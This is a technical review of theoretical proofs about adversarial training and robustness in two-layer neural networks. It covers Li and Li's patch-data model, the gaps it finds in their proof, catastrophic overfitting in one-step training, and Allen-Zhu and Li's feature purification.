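The cubic region ends when βB reaches ϱ. After that the slope is 1, so B grows at a steady rate and takes roughly k·log(d)/η more steps to bring the class score to log d. In the same stage A would need about k·√d/η steps to double, because it is still close to its starting value of about 1/√d. For large d, the class score therefore reaches log d long before A changes much.

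After that, the loss itself puts on the brakes. If the true class has a score of s·log d and the others have scores near zero, then 1 − p_i is roughly (k − 1)/d^s. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, a score of log d ≈ 9.2 leaves 1 − p_i at about 0.0009, and twice that score leaves it at about 0.00000009. Each further increase of log d takes about d times as long as the one before. After any polynomial number of steps, then, the score is still of order log d. Li and Li's final result for standard training is

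the largest B is Θ(log d), and the largest A is O(polylog(d)/√d).

One might expect A to catch up eventually, since its updates never quite stop. But A and B share the factor (η/k)·(1 − p_i), and B's growth puts a limit on how much of it there is to go round. Once B is in the linear region, every unit of that factor, summed over steps, raises B by n_N·β. B rises by only about log d in total, so the sum is also about log d at most. For each such unit, A gains n_R·α³·A²/ϱ², which is around 1/d. Up to logarithmic factors, A therefore gains about 1/d on top of the 1/√d it already has, which is negligible. (The theorem covers polynomially many steps. It doesn't describe the limit of infinite training.)

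### Other proofs that standard training ends in a fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) had already proved that gradient descent can learn a non-robust network even when a robust one exists, before Li and Li did. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal points of length √d, and measured perturbations by Euclidean length. They constructed a network that correctly classifies the training points under all perturbations much shorter than √d, and proved that training instead leads to a network that one of these perturbations can fool. The same vector, up to its sign, works for every training point.

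That result covers only training points, and if they are orthogonal, their number can be at most about the input dimension. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by assuming that clusters of points, rather than individual points, are nearly orthogonal. The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions, each with a centre of length √d and a label of +1 or −1. The trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but if each label has a constant fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the network's answer on nearly all of those inputs. A robust network for the same data withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8.

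The proof relies on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, rather than tracking the weights through training. Once the average loss over n training inputs is below 1/n, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the length of the weight vector while giving every training input a margin of at least 1. Frei and colleagues show that the network is not robust at any such point. The result doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights, but it holds only in the limit, and convergence to that limit can be extremely slow.

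*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tracks how the weights change during training. It studies clusters with exactly orthogonal centres and a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed second layer. After a finite number of steps, every neuron with a positive output weight has a weight vector close to a multiple of the *sum* of all the positive centres, and similarly for the negative class. The result requires demanding conditions: the dimension d must be at least of order k¹⁰, the training set at least of order k⁷, and the initial weights very small.

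A small example without noise shows why averaging is fragile. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 16 clusters, eight for each label, so every centre has length 100. Scale the averaging network so that a positive centre scores 1. An attacker subtracts t times every positive centre and adds t times every negative centre. Each of the 16 changes lowers the score by t, so the prediction flips at t = 1/16, when the perturbation has length (1/16) × √16 × 100 = 25. Now suppose the network instead has one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold halfway to its cluster's centre. The attacker has to remove half of one centre to turn off its neuron and add half of another to turn on a neuron for the opposite label, which takes a perturbation of length about 71. The averaging network is easier to fool because it is sensitive to all 16 directions on every input, although each input contains only one of the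 centres.

These cluster results are clearer evidence against standard training than Theorem 4.3 is. They show that a robust network with the same general architecture exists, so the lack of robustness clearly comes from gradient descent. In the patch model, it is unclear whether any choice of parameters makes the summing network robust in the assumed regime.

However, Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that standard training on similar cluster data gives a robust network if one replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. In the patch model, a polynomial activation ruins robustness instead. The tensor power argument suggests an explanation for the difference. When growth depends steeply on the current value, one feature tends to take over each neuron. With cluster data, this leaves one cluster per neuron, which is the robust arrangement.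 In the patch model, each input contains both features, and v takes over.

Robustness also depends on the labels used in training. Li and colleagues proved that training a ReLU network on their clustered data also produces a robust classifier if the network learns to predict which cluster an input came from, and the cluster probabilities are added up for each label only afterward. They also gave an example of a fragile network that predicts the clusters just as well, so the robustness comes from the combination of the extra labels and gradient descent.

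### How the attack changes the updates

Adversarial training applies the same update rule to perturbed inputs. If Li and Li's one-step attack has step size η̃, it lowers the v_y coordinate of a non-robust-feature patch by

min{ ε, η̃·(the sum over the class's filters s of φ′(βB_s)·B_s) }.

While the filters are in the cubic region, φ′(βB_s)·B_s equals β²·B_s³/ϱ². What is left of the non-robust feature after the attack is therefore

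β̃ = β − min{ ε, η̃·β²·(the sum of B_s³)/ϱ² },

and for the robust feature

α̃ = α − min{ ε, η̃·α²·(the sum of A_s³)/ϱ² }.

The updates are the same as before, with α̃ and β̃ in place of α and β and with p_i computed on the perturbed input:

A increases by c·n_R·α̃³·A²,

B increases by c·n_N·β̃³·B².

This is Lemma 5.2 in slightly different notation. Li and Li factor out α³ and β³ and write the surviving fractions as 1 − min{ε/α, …} and 1 − min{ε/β, …}. If the attack overshoots and β̃ becomes negative, B does not change, because the filter's response is then negative and φ is flat there. In that case the formula incorrectly gives a decreasing B.

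Li and Li use an approximation sign in this lemma because it leaves out some side effects. The attack moves each patch along the weights of the filters that respond to it, so it also subtracts a little v_y from robust-feature patches and a little u_y from non-robust-feature patches. Late in training, subtracting v_y lowers B, which helps. Early on, subtracting u_y can slow A's growth in filters that respond to the non-robust-feature patches. Their appendix includes both effects in the exact updates but does not bound them separately. Filters that start with a positive A and a negative B should avoid the early slowdown, so it probably delays A's growth without stopping it.

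### First B grows, then A

At the start, A and B are small and their cubes are much smaller, so the attack barely changes the input. Training then proceeds as it does without an attack, and B grows larger than A.

The attack strengthens as B grows, until it removes all of v from the perturbed inputs and B gradually stops growing. The cap at ε doesn't prevent this, because ε/β is at least 1. In Li and Li's simulation, η̃ = 1,000 and ϱ = 1, so β̃ reaches zero when the sum of the B_s³ is 0.001. If one filter dominates, its B is then 0.1, whereas in standard training it would grow past 1.

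Under standard training, growth in B brings p_i close to 1, so the loss becomes small and the updates to A stop. Under adversarial training, B stops growing while the filters' responses are still weak, and the perturbed inputs no longer contain v. On these inputs, 1 − p_i therefore stays near its starting value of 1 − 1/k, and A keeps growing.

The attack on u also strengthens as A grows, but here the cap matters because the attack can remove at most ε. Since ε/α is below 1, at least α − ε survives in every robust-feature patch, and A's growth rate never falls below n_R·(α − ε)³. With ε = 1.2, as in the simulation, the cubed factor is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 instead of α³ = 8. At full attack strength, A still reaches the same size but takes about 16 times as many steps.

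From then on, A repeats what B did in standard training. It passes B, leaves the cubic region when αA reaches ϱ, and grows steadily until the score on *perturbed* inputs reaches order log d. The loss then brings it almost to a standstill. Lemma E.11 gives the final orders:

| Largest value over the filters | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| A (robust feature) | O(polylog(d)/√d) | Θ(log d) |
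| B (non-robust feature) | Θ(log d) | Õ(1/d^c₀) |
| Components along other classes' features | O(polylog(d)/√d) | O(polylog(d)/√d) |

The constant c₀, between 0 and 1, sets the attack's step size, η̃ = d^c₀, and the tilde in Õ hides logarithmic factors. The exponent in B's final order, d^(−c₀), looks like a mistake. B stalls when the sum of its *cubes* is about 1/η̃, so B itself is about d^(−c₀/3). Both orders tend to zero as d grows, so A still ends up far larger than B.

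### What the budget does in these equations

The budget enters Lemma 5.2 only as a cap on how much of each feature the attack can remove. Suppose the attack is always at full strength, as it would roughly be for FGSM. The growth rates are then n_R·(α − ε)³ for A and n_N·(β − ε)³ for B, with zero in place of any negative bracket. This is a heuristic reading of the equations, not a theorem, and it ignores the side effects described above. For the running example it gives:

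| Budget ε | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.32 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The same ε takes a larger fraction from the weaker feature, and cubing magnifies the difference. The two rates cross near ε = 0.32, well before the attacker can erase v. In general, with r = (n_N/n_R)^(1/3), they cross at

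ε = (r·β − α)/(r − 1).

This is positive exactly when n_N·β³ exceeds n_R·α³, which is when B would grow faster without an attack. It is always below β because α is larger than β.

If A and B started equal and the attack were at full strength from the first step, any budget above 0.32 would favour A. But Li and Li's attack is weak while the weights are small, which lets B pull ahead early. Suppose the attack has no effect until B has grown fourfold, and is at full strength from then on. By that point A has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − (8/15) × 0.75) ≈ 1.67, so B is 2.4 times as large as A. The outcome then depends on each one's growth rate times its current value, so A needs a growth rate 2.4 times B's. That raises the threshold budget from 0.32 to about 0.57.

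When the attack reaches full strength, B is around d^(−c₀/3) and A is around d^(−1/2), so the ratio B/A grows like a power of d. When d is large, no fixed advantage in A's growth rate can make up for that. For A to overtake B, B's growth rate must be almost zero, which requires a budget very close to β or above it. This is presumably why Li and Li need ε > β, and it suggests that the requirement comes from how their attack scales with the gradient. An attack that used its full budget from the start might work with a much smaller budget.

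A's growth slows sharply as ε approaches α and stops at ε = α. But the equations only describe which feature the filters learn, not whether the resulting classifier is robust. At ε = 1.2 they predict that A easily dominates, although that budget exceeds the α/2 limit for any classifier. Even at the crossing, ε = 0.32, a summing network built purely on u would fail, because in this example it tolerates budgets only up to about 0.12.

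## What the patch-data proof assumes, premise by premise

The growth of A and B explains which feature a filter learns. Theorem 4.4 is a much stronger claim, that no perturbation within the budget makes the trained network misclassify. Li and Li get from feature growth to this theorem in about half a page, and their argument omits two terms that are large under their own assumptions. Their account of feature growth holds up better, although it needs much smaller initial weights than the paper specifies.

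Lemmas D.16 to D.28 cover adversarial training without noise, and Lemmas E.9 to E.11 extend the result to noisy training sets. Eight of the first thirteen lemmas have one-line proofs that refer to a lemma about standard training. That is often harmless, but an attack adds terms that standard training doesn't have, and several of them matter. The ICLR record of Li and Li's paper lists no erratum, and no published reply seems to raise the points below. These points are interpretations of the printed proof, and Li and Li may have answers to them.

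### The rival class's output

Lemma D.28 derives robustness from the learned features. It shows that, for an input of class y and any perturbation within the budget, the true class's output is at least of order log d, while every other class's output is at most o(log d).

The problem is in the upper bound. In a robust-feature patch, a filter w_j of the rival class j responds with

w_j·(α·u_y + δ) = α·C + w_j·δ,

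where C is the filter's small component along u_y. The lemma bounds this by a constant times α·C, which is about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. So it treats w_j·δ as negligible. But the attacker can choose δ = ε·u_j, which makes w_j·δ equal to ε·A_j, and by Lemma E.11 every class has a filter with A of order log d. The missing term therefore has the same order as the true class's output. This is the attack that adds another class's robust feature. Li and Li did allow for it in Proposition 3.2, with the factor P dropped, but in D.28 the term is absent altogether.

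If the model has learned every class's features equally well, the lemma with the term restored requires n_R(α − ε) > P·ε, but the density condition rules this out.

The training attack in the theorem only lowers the true class's output F_y, and adding u_j doesn't do that. Li and Li write, without proving it, that their analysis extends to an attack on the margin, F_y minus the largest rival output. They may well be right, but training against that attack wouldn't fix the problem. On an unperturbed patch of class y, a rival filter's response is around 1/√d, so the slope of the smoothed ReLU there is around 1/d, or zero if the response is negative. The attack step is proportional to that slope. An attacker at test time can move the u_j coordinate by ε, but the training attack moves it by only about η̃·log(d)/d, which tends to zero because η̃ = d^c₀ with c₀ below 1.

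The proof's growth equations would not hold under a training attack strong enough to find u_j. Suppose the attack adds ε·u_j to every patch for one rival class j, and each class is the rival equally often. Late in training, inputs of class i then raise A_i in proportion to n_R(α − ε), while attacked inputs of other classes lower A_i in proportion to P·ε. So A_i keeps growing only if n_R(α − ε) > P·ε, which is again the condition for a summing network to be robust.

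### The random weights that training starts from

The second missing term comes from initialisation. Each initial weight has variance 1/d, so a filter starts with an l1 norm of about 0.8√d. A filter's random part, r, is the part that lies outside all the features. An attacker who adds ε·sign(r) to a patch raises the filter's response by about 0.8·ε·√d. At d = 10,000 and ε = 1.1, the increase is about 88, while the class outputs that the proof tracks are of order log d ≈ 9.2. If ε stays of constant order, the gap widens as d grows.

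This attack needs to target only one filter of the rival class. The random parts of the other filters point in unrelated directions, so the same shift changes each of their responses by only about ε, and each class has only polylog(d) filters. If the random part remains after training, then for large d the attack makes the classifier predict the rival class on nearly every input.

The printed proof doesn't show that the random part of each filter disappears. Lemma D.16 introduces coefficients E for the random parts, and Lemmas D.17 and D.18 give their updates, but no later lemma bounds them. Lemma D.28 leaves out the random part, and Lemma E.9, which covers the noisy case, writes every filter as its whole initial weight vector plus features and noise.

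Adversarial training does push against r to some extent. The attack moves each patch against the filters that respond to it, and training on the moved patch then subtracts a little of r from those filters. But there is a limit to how far this can go, as a short argument shows:

1. An input of the filter's own class changes w by adding a positive multiple of the perturbed patch x̃.
2. It does so only if w·x̃ is positive, since otherwise the activation's slope is zero.
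3. Adding a vector that has a positive inner product with w always makes w longer.

So r can shrink only if A and B grow enough to make up for the lost length. (Inputs of other classes can shorten a filter, but only through its tiny overlaps with their features and filters.) A filter that never learns a feature therefore keeps a random part of length about 1.

There should be many such filters, because about a quarter start with A and B both negative and so respond to neither feature of their own class. The training attack doesn't use them, because the gradient of F_y doesn't involve filters that don't respond, but an attacker at test time can. By this calculation, the trained network is fragile at the printed initial scale when d is large, however well its best filters have learned u. Training longer wouldn't fix this, because raising the true class's output from log d to √d would take around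 e^√d steps.

### How much smaller weights would help

The random part also interferes during training, through a term that Lemma D.22 omits. When a robust-feature patch excites a filter, the attack moves the patch by −g·w, where g = η̃·φ′(αA). That lowers the filter's own response by g·‖w‖², and at first nearly all of ‖w‖² comes from r. In the cubic region, the response to the attacked patch is then roughly

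αA − η̃·(αA)²·‖r‖²/ϱ²,

which reaches zero when αA = ϱ²/(η̃·‖r‖²). With ‖r‖ = 1 and η̃ = d^c₀, A stalls at around d^(−c₀), up to logarithmic factors.

B stalls at the same order for the same reason. Lemma E.11 gives this order for B, so the exponent that looked like a mistake may be justified. But the argument applies equally to A, which is supposed to reach log d. Some slower process might make A grow again, but the proof doesn't address this possibility.

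Both problems get smaller as the initial weights do. The table compares two scales at d = 10,000, with ε = 1.1, α = 2.4, η̃ = 10 and ϱ = 1.

| | Variance 1/d | Variance 1/d² |
|---|---|---|
| Typical initial weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Length of the random part | 1 | 0.01 |
| Its l1 norm | 80 | 0.8 |
| Largest shift in one filter's response to one patch | 88 | 0.88 |
| Value at which A stalls | about 0.04 | no stall |

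The attacker can add up such shifts over all m filters and P patches, so a full proof would need weights smaller by roughly another factor of mP, which is polylogarithmic if P is constant. A would then need about d/η steps to start growing noticeably instead of √d/η, which is still polynomial. Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, might also work, though it would change the other equations.

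The paper is inconsistent about the scale. Li and Li set the variance to 1/d in their definitions but write 1/poly(d) in the proof overview. Their simulation already uses the smaller scale, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at d = 100, which is a variance of 1/d². The simulation also gives some reason to doubt the stalling formula. With the listed η̃ of 1,000, the formula predicts that A should stop at 0.05, but Li and Li report that A keeps growing. Either the formula, which covers one filter and no noise, leaves out something important, or the attack in the code is weaker than the listed value suggests.

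Leftover dense components in the weights are a known source of fragility. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li describe removing them as one goal of adversarial training, but their proof concerns a different data model.

### Constants that also have to grow

Appendix B.3 sets the sizes of all the quantities in the proof, with α, β, ε and P all Θ(1) and α ≫ ε > β. No sequence of data distributions satisfies both conditions, because α ≫ ε requires α/ε to outgrow every constant, but the ratio of two Θ(1) quantities is bounded. This conflict arises even without requiring dense non-robust features.

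This matters because the proof uses both, in different steps. The tensor power lemma, as printed, assumes that growth rates such as n_N·β³ have constant order. The comparison with rival classes requires α/ε to grow faster than P.

Reading everything as constants is kinder to the growth account. B then needs only a fixed-factor lead, say n_N·β³ at twice n_R·α³, provided the largest starting values of A and B are nearly equal. Lemma D.3 says only that they have the same order, which would allow A to start ten times higher. For Gaussian weights, however, the ratio of the two maxima does tend to 1 as the number of filters grows, so a sharper version of the lemma would do. (The convergence is slow, because the number of filters is only polylogarithmic in d.)

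If the ratios grow instead, the growth rates may no longer be constant, and one would have to restate the tensor power lemma, which looks routine. Neither reading provides both Theorem 4.3 and the robustness claim of Theorem 4.4 for the same data, as long as each class's filters lie along its own features. Standard training fails only when there are many non-robust patches, and the attacker can use those same patches to add u_j.

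Two of the borrowed steps in the growth argument also need fixing. Lemma D.23 applies the tensor power lemma with A as the faster-growing number, presumably by mistake, since B grows faster at that stage. The tensor power lemma also requires B's growth rate to stay at constant order, but the attack drives that rate to zero. Stopping the argument when the attack has removed half of v avoids this problem, because B is already much larger than A by then.

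Lemma D.24 must show that B stays small while A slowly grows. Its proof refers to Lemma D.10, which shows that the slower feature barely moves during a short period, but the period in D.24 is long, around √d/η steps. In the noiseless equations, B stays small for a different reason. Its growth rate falls to zero at the value where the attack erases v, and B never passes that value if the steps are small.

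With these repairs and small initial weights, the sequence from the previous section seems sound in the noiseless model.

### Noise and the number of training inputs

By Lemma E.10, the inner product of any filter with any training noise vector stays at Õ(1/√d). The lemma's proof is one of those that refer back to standard training. Without such a bound, the patch-data proof couldn't rule out robust overfitting.

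Small inner products aren't enough against an l-infinity attacker, though, because the attack's effect depends on the l1 norm of the noise in the filter. A rough estimate assumes that each input has one robust-feature patch and that every input of the class contributes equally to the filter. Under the scaling in Appendix B.3, each noise vector has length about 1. While the filter learns A·u from N/k inputs, the noise partly averages out, leaving a noise part of length around A·√(k/N) and l1 norm around A·√(kd/N), up to constants. The attacker can shift the response by ε times this l1 norm. For the shift to be small compared with (α − ε)·A, the number of training inputs per class, N/k, must be well above d.

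The theorem's N = poly(d) allows this but doesn't require it, since √d is also a polynomial bound. The simulation has about 50 inputs per class and 100 coordinates. Smaller initial weights would also require a smaller bound in the noise premise, because if A starts near 1/d, noise responses of size 1/√d would be much larger than A.

Other patch models show that one can't assume the noise terms are small. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a few training inputs have a signal that the network can't learn robustly. Adversarial training then memorizes noise in at least one of them, and the robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1) even though the robust training error vanishes. Li and Li (2025) proved in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that training itself converges to robust memorization in another patch model with a much wider network.

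### Features on separate axes, in a two-layer network

Definition 2.1 puts each feature on a coordinate axis of its own. The proof relies on this in at least three places.

- *Erasing a feature.* An attacker removes β·v by changing one coordinate by β. Suppose instead that the robust feature, with α = 2.4, is spread evenly over nine coordinates. It then has a strength of 0.8 in each, and a budget of 1.1 erases it completely. So a robust feature has to be strong in single coordinates, and a large overall length is no substitute.
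- *Separate equations.* Only inputs of class i contain u_i, which is why A has such a simple update. If u_i and u_j overlapped, each class's inputs would push the other class's filters down along the shared direction.
- *Clipping.* The attack caps each coordinate separately. For a feature on one axis, this changes the strength but not the direction. For a feature spread unevenly over many coordinates it can change both, and the perturbed patch then no longer has the tidy form given in Lemma D.17. (Strictly speaking, the lemma already has this problem with the random part, which the cap rescales evenly only if no coordinate reaches ε.)

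Li and Li say that their results extend easily to other l_p norms with p ≥ 2. A Euclidean budget for the whole input nearly removes the problem with initial weights, since the attacker can shift a filter's response in a patch by at most ε times the filter's length, but the counting problem remains. Erasing v from all n_N patches takes a budget of at least β·√n_N. An attacker with that budget can instead add (ε/√P)·u_j to every patch, which raises the rival's total by √P·ε in units of A. That is more than n_N·β, and therefore more than the true class's n_R·α under the density condition.

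The two-layer premise is harder to relax. Because training changes only the filters, and the output is a plain sum of their responses, the gradient of each filter's response with respect to a patch is a multiple of that filter. The proof uses this to show that the attack on a non-robust patch subtracts v. In a deeper network, the gradient is a product of several layers that all change during training, and the features have to emerge in the lower layers. Li and Li leave deep networks, multi-step attacks such as PGD, and a more realistic setup to future work. They don't list the initial scale, the rival term or the conflict in Appendix B.3 among their limitations.

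### One gradient step instead of many

PGD would make little difference in the idealised patch network. If the filters of class y contain only positive amounts of u_y and v_y, the worst attack on F_y lowers those two coordinates by ε in every patch. Late in training, one large gradient step does nearly the same wherever the filters respond strongly. PGD would do more than that single step if it also attacked the rival class's output and started from a random point within the budget, because the rival's filters would then respond to some of the random changes and give the attack a gradient to follow.

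In real networks, the number of steps matters a great deal. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) credits Wong and colleagues with discovering catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in one-step training, in 2020. They avoided it at moderate budgets by starting from a random point within the budget and taking a step of 1.25ε. A later variant that works at larger budgets draws the random start from a range twice as large and doesn't clip the result. Researchers have since tried many other fixes, including added randomness, penalties on abnormal adversarial examples, and step sizes that adapt during training, which are surveyed in *SORA* (2026).

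Pan offers a theory of why a collapsed network doesn't recover. He measured networks along the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights that was still robust. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. Since the loss hardly changes in that direction, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back. Pan states this as an informal proposition, and it is a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why it starts.

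In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of how catastrophic overfitting starts. A one-step perturbation depends on the network that produced it, so it carries information about that network as well as the image. The network can learn to recognise this information about itself, a process they call self-fitting, and some of its channels come to specialise in it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the perturbation works like a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label.

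Self-fitting may be possible in the patch model. By Lemma D.17, the attack subtracts some of the random parts of class y's own filters from the patches of class y. All attacked inputs of that class can therefore share a faint pattern that reveals the label, and a filter of class y that points opposite to the subtracted parts will respond to it. This would show up in the unbounded coefficients E. It is unclear whether the network would learn the pattern within polynomial time, but the proof needs to rule this out and does not. Smaller initial weights would make the pattern fainter.

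Patch data also contain the kind of feature that seems to cause collapse. Sanyal, Bibi and colleagues (2022) induced catastrophic overfitting by adding to images easy features that help with ordinary classification but can't provide robustness on their own. The non-robust feature v fits this description. In a kernel analysis, *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) found that networks trained with FGSM resemble those from standard training and are quite unlike those trained with PGD, and concluded that collapsed networks rely on non-robust features. The patch equations instead predict that v stays suppressed once the attack can erase it.

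One possible reason for the difference is that Li and Li's attack, unlike FGSM, barely moves coordinates with tiny gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on few coordinates, as those of a trained patch network do. The paper replaces the FGSM step with one based on a different norm. In three control runs that used the same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step, one collapsed.

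The starting weights matter in practice too. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM is prone to collapse when training starts from scratch but is surprisingly stable when it fine-tunes a pretrained network. A theorem about random initial weights doesn't cover fine-tuning.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives a convergence proof for adversarial training with PGD. It covers two-layer networks of any width with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope s between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ν, and a linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin γ larger than ν. The proof relies on two changes: PGD maximises −log(1 + e^z), where z is the score for the correct label, instead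 of the usual log(1 + e^(−z)), and a perturbation counts as a success only if it makes the network wrong by at least a certain amount. Under these conditions, PGD provably finds a nearly optimal attack, and training provably brings the rate of successful attacks below any chosen level in polynomial time.

With their scaling, that required amount is at least 2ν(1 − s), while a perturbation of length ν can change the normalised output by at most ν. If s is below 1/2, as it usually is in practice, an attack can therefore succeed only on an input that the network already gets wrong without any attack. In that range the theorem limits only ordinary errors, not errors caused by an attack. Mianjy and Arora point out that shrinking the output weights can make the required amount arbitrarily small, but this shrinks the effect of every perturbation by the same factor. The requirement disappears at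 s = 1, where the network is linear.

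## The sparse-coding proof: removing the fragile part of each feature

Four years before the patch-data paper, Allen-Zhu and Li proved a similar theorem in *Feature Purification* (FOCS 2021), but they explain the effect of adversarial training differently. In their model, standard training finds the right features but leaves a small amount of all the other features in every filter, and adversarial training removes it. Their network also has thresholds, so it avoids the counting problem of a plain sum over patches.

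### A few features out of many

An input is x = Mz + ξ, where M is a d × d matrix whose orthonormal columns M_1, …, M_d are the features, and ξ is noise. The hidden vector z specifies how much of each feature the input contains. About k of its d entries are nonzero, with k somewhat below √d. The nonzero entries are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and have absolute values between 1/√k and 1.

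The label is the sign of a linear function of z in which every coefficient has constant order. Each feature present in the input therefore pushes the function's value toward one class or the other, and stronger signals push it further. No feature is non-robust in the sense of the patch model, because a perturbation much shorter than 1/√k can't erase or create even one signal.

The network has two layers. A filter w contributes to the score only if the magnitude of its response w·x exceeds a threshold b.

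Here is an example without noise, for use in the rest of this section. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, and let every nonzero entry of z be +0.1 or −0.1. Flip the signs of features where necessary, so that every coefficient in the label function is +1. The label is then the sign of S, the sum of the entries of z. An input with 55 positive and 45 negative entries has S = 1, which is a typical size. The threshold is 0.05, and a response beyond it passes through unchanged. (The real network subtracts b from such responses, which doesn't affect the argument.)

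### A mixture that clean inputs hide

The ideal filter for feature i is M_i itself. Suppose that standard training instead produces

w_i = M_i + 0.01·(M_1 + M_2 + … + M_d).

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a small dense mixture. Each feature in it has a hundredth of the weight of M_i. On the input above, the filter's response is z_i + 0.01·S, which is 0.11, 0.01 or −0.09 instead of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The same filters pass the threshold as before, and the classifier is still right. The mixture also shifts every active filter's response towards the correct label, which raises the total score from 1 to 2.

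If an attacker lowers every entry of z by 0.0002, which is 0.2% of a signal, the change to z_i itself is negligible. But the mixture adds up 10,000 such changes, each with weight 0.01, so every filter's response falls by about 0.02. With 100 active filters, the total score falls by 2, which is enough to cancel the score.

The mixture has little effect on sparse inputs because they contain only 100 of the 10,000 features, with mixed signs. But an attacker can use all 10,000 with the same sign.

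Without the mixture, the attacker has to reduce the votes directly. Lowering each of the 100 nonzero entries by 0.01 takes the score from 1 to 0. For features on coordinate axes, the table gives the smallest perturbation that cancels the score on this input and how its size scales, ignoring constants. The linear classifier adds up all the entries of x.

| Classifier | l-infinity size | Euclidean length |
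|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 (1/d) | 0.01 (1/√d) |
| Thresholds, with the mixture | 0.0002 (1/k²) | 0.02 (√d/k²) |
| Thresholds, without the mixture | 0.01 (1/k) | 0.1 (1/√k) |

Removing the mixture improves robustness fiftyfold under the l-infinity norm but only fivefold under the Euclidean norm. An l-infinity attacker can alter all 10,000 coordinates by as much as it could alter one, and the mixture is what makes those coordinates matter.

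### Where the mixture comes from

The weight of 0.01 in the example comes from calculating the average gradient step as if the loss were equally steep on all inputs.

1. When filter i is active, a gradient step on an input with label y = ±1 adds a small multiple of y·x to it. The component along M_j therefore changes in proportion to y·z_j.
2. With 100 voters, any one of them agrees with the majority about 54% of the time, a net advantage of 0.08.
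3. Filter i is active only when feature i is present, so the average of y·z_i in these steps is 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008.
4. Any other feature j is present in only 1% of those inputs, which makes the average of y·z_j 0.00008.

So the filter gains a hundred times as much of its own feature as of each of the others. In general the ratio is of order d/k. Every feature correlates with the label, so gradient descent adds a little of each one to every filter, and nothing in the unperturbed data prevents this. More data wouldn't help, because the correlation is a property of the data distribution.

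This also explains why a filter specialises. Its random initial weights align slightly more with one feature than with the others, and the threshold keeps the filter inactive on most inputs that lack this feature, so it then learns mainly from inputs that contain the feature.

### How the attack removes it

Adversarial training replaces y·x by y·(x + δ) in the update. Take an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.001 that pushes every feature against the label. This subtracts 0.001 from each of the averages above:

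- the filter's own feature changes by 0.008 − 0.001 = 0.007, so it continues to grow;
- each feature in the mixture changes by 0.00008 − 0.001 = −0.00092, so the mixture shrinks.

Any budget between 0.00008 and 0.008 gives the same pair of signs. These limits scale like 1/d and 1/k, so the window gets wider as inputs become sparser relative to the dimension. Below it, the attack is too weak to reverse the growth of the mixture. Above it, the attack starts to undo the feature as well. (This is a rough calculation from the averages, not a condition in the theorem.)

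A single gradient is enough to find the right direction for the attack. Allen-Zhu and Li use the fast gradient method (FGM), which moves the input along the gradient by a fixed Euclidean length, whereas FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount. The gradient of the score is the sum of the active filters. In the example, the filters' 100 individual features are orthogonal, so they add up to a vector of length 10, while their mixtures all point the same way and add up to a vector of length 100. Nearly all of the FGM step is therefore in the direction of the mixture.

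As the mixture shrinks, its share of the gradient shrinks too, and the attack direction shifts towards the features themselves. With a Euclidean budget of 0.05, the two effects on the mixture balance out when its weight has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.00016. The remaining mixture is too small to help an attacker with the same budget much.

### What the theorems guarantee

Allen-Zhu and Li prove results about both kinds of training for the same data and network, given polynomially many training inputs and steps.

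After standard training, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But a perturbation of Euclidean length about √d/k², up to a small power of d, makes it misclassify nearly all of them. The perturbation follows the dense direction from the example, which weights each feature by its coefficient in the label function.

Training then continues from these weights, with FGM perturbations of length at most 1/(√k·d^c₀), where c₀ is a small positive constant. The resulting network's robust test error tends to zero against all perturbations up to that length, whatever method the attacker uses.

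The signal size 1/√k is a natural limit, since a longer perturbation could erase a whole signal, or shift 100 of them a little and change the vote. The theorem reaches this limit up to the factor d^c₀. The two results overlap, so that one budget defeats standard training but not adversarial training, only if √d/k² is smaller than 1/√k, which requires k to be above about d^(1/3). With d = 10,000, k has to lie in the fairly narrow range between roughly 22 and 100. When inputs are sparser, the mixture has too little weight for a Euclidean attacker to exploit with a perturbation shorter than 1/√k.

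### The l-infinity version

Theorem F.4, in the appendix, covers l-infinity perturbations, and its radius is much smaller. It guarantees robustness for budgets up to

ε = 1/(k^1.75 · ‖M‖_∞ · d^c₀).

The norm ‖M‖_∞ measures how widely the features are spread over the coordinates. It is 1 if every feature lies on its own axis and about √d if every feature is spread evenly over all coordinates. The bound has to depend on this norm because, with the same budget per coordinate, an attacker can change a spread-out feature much more than one that lies on a single axis.

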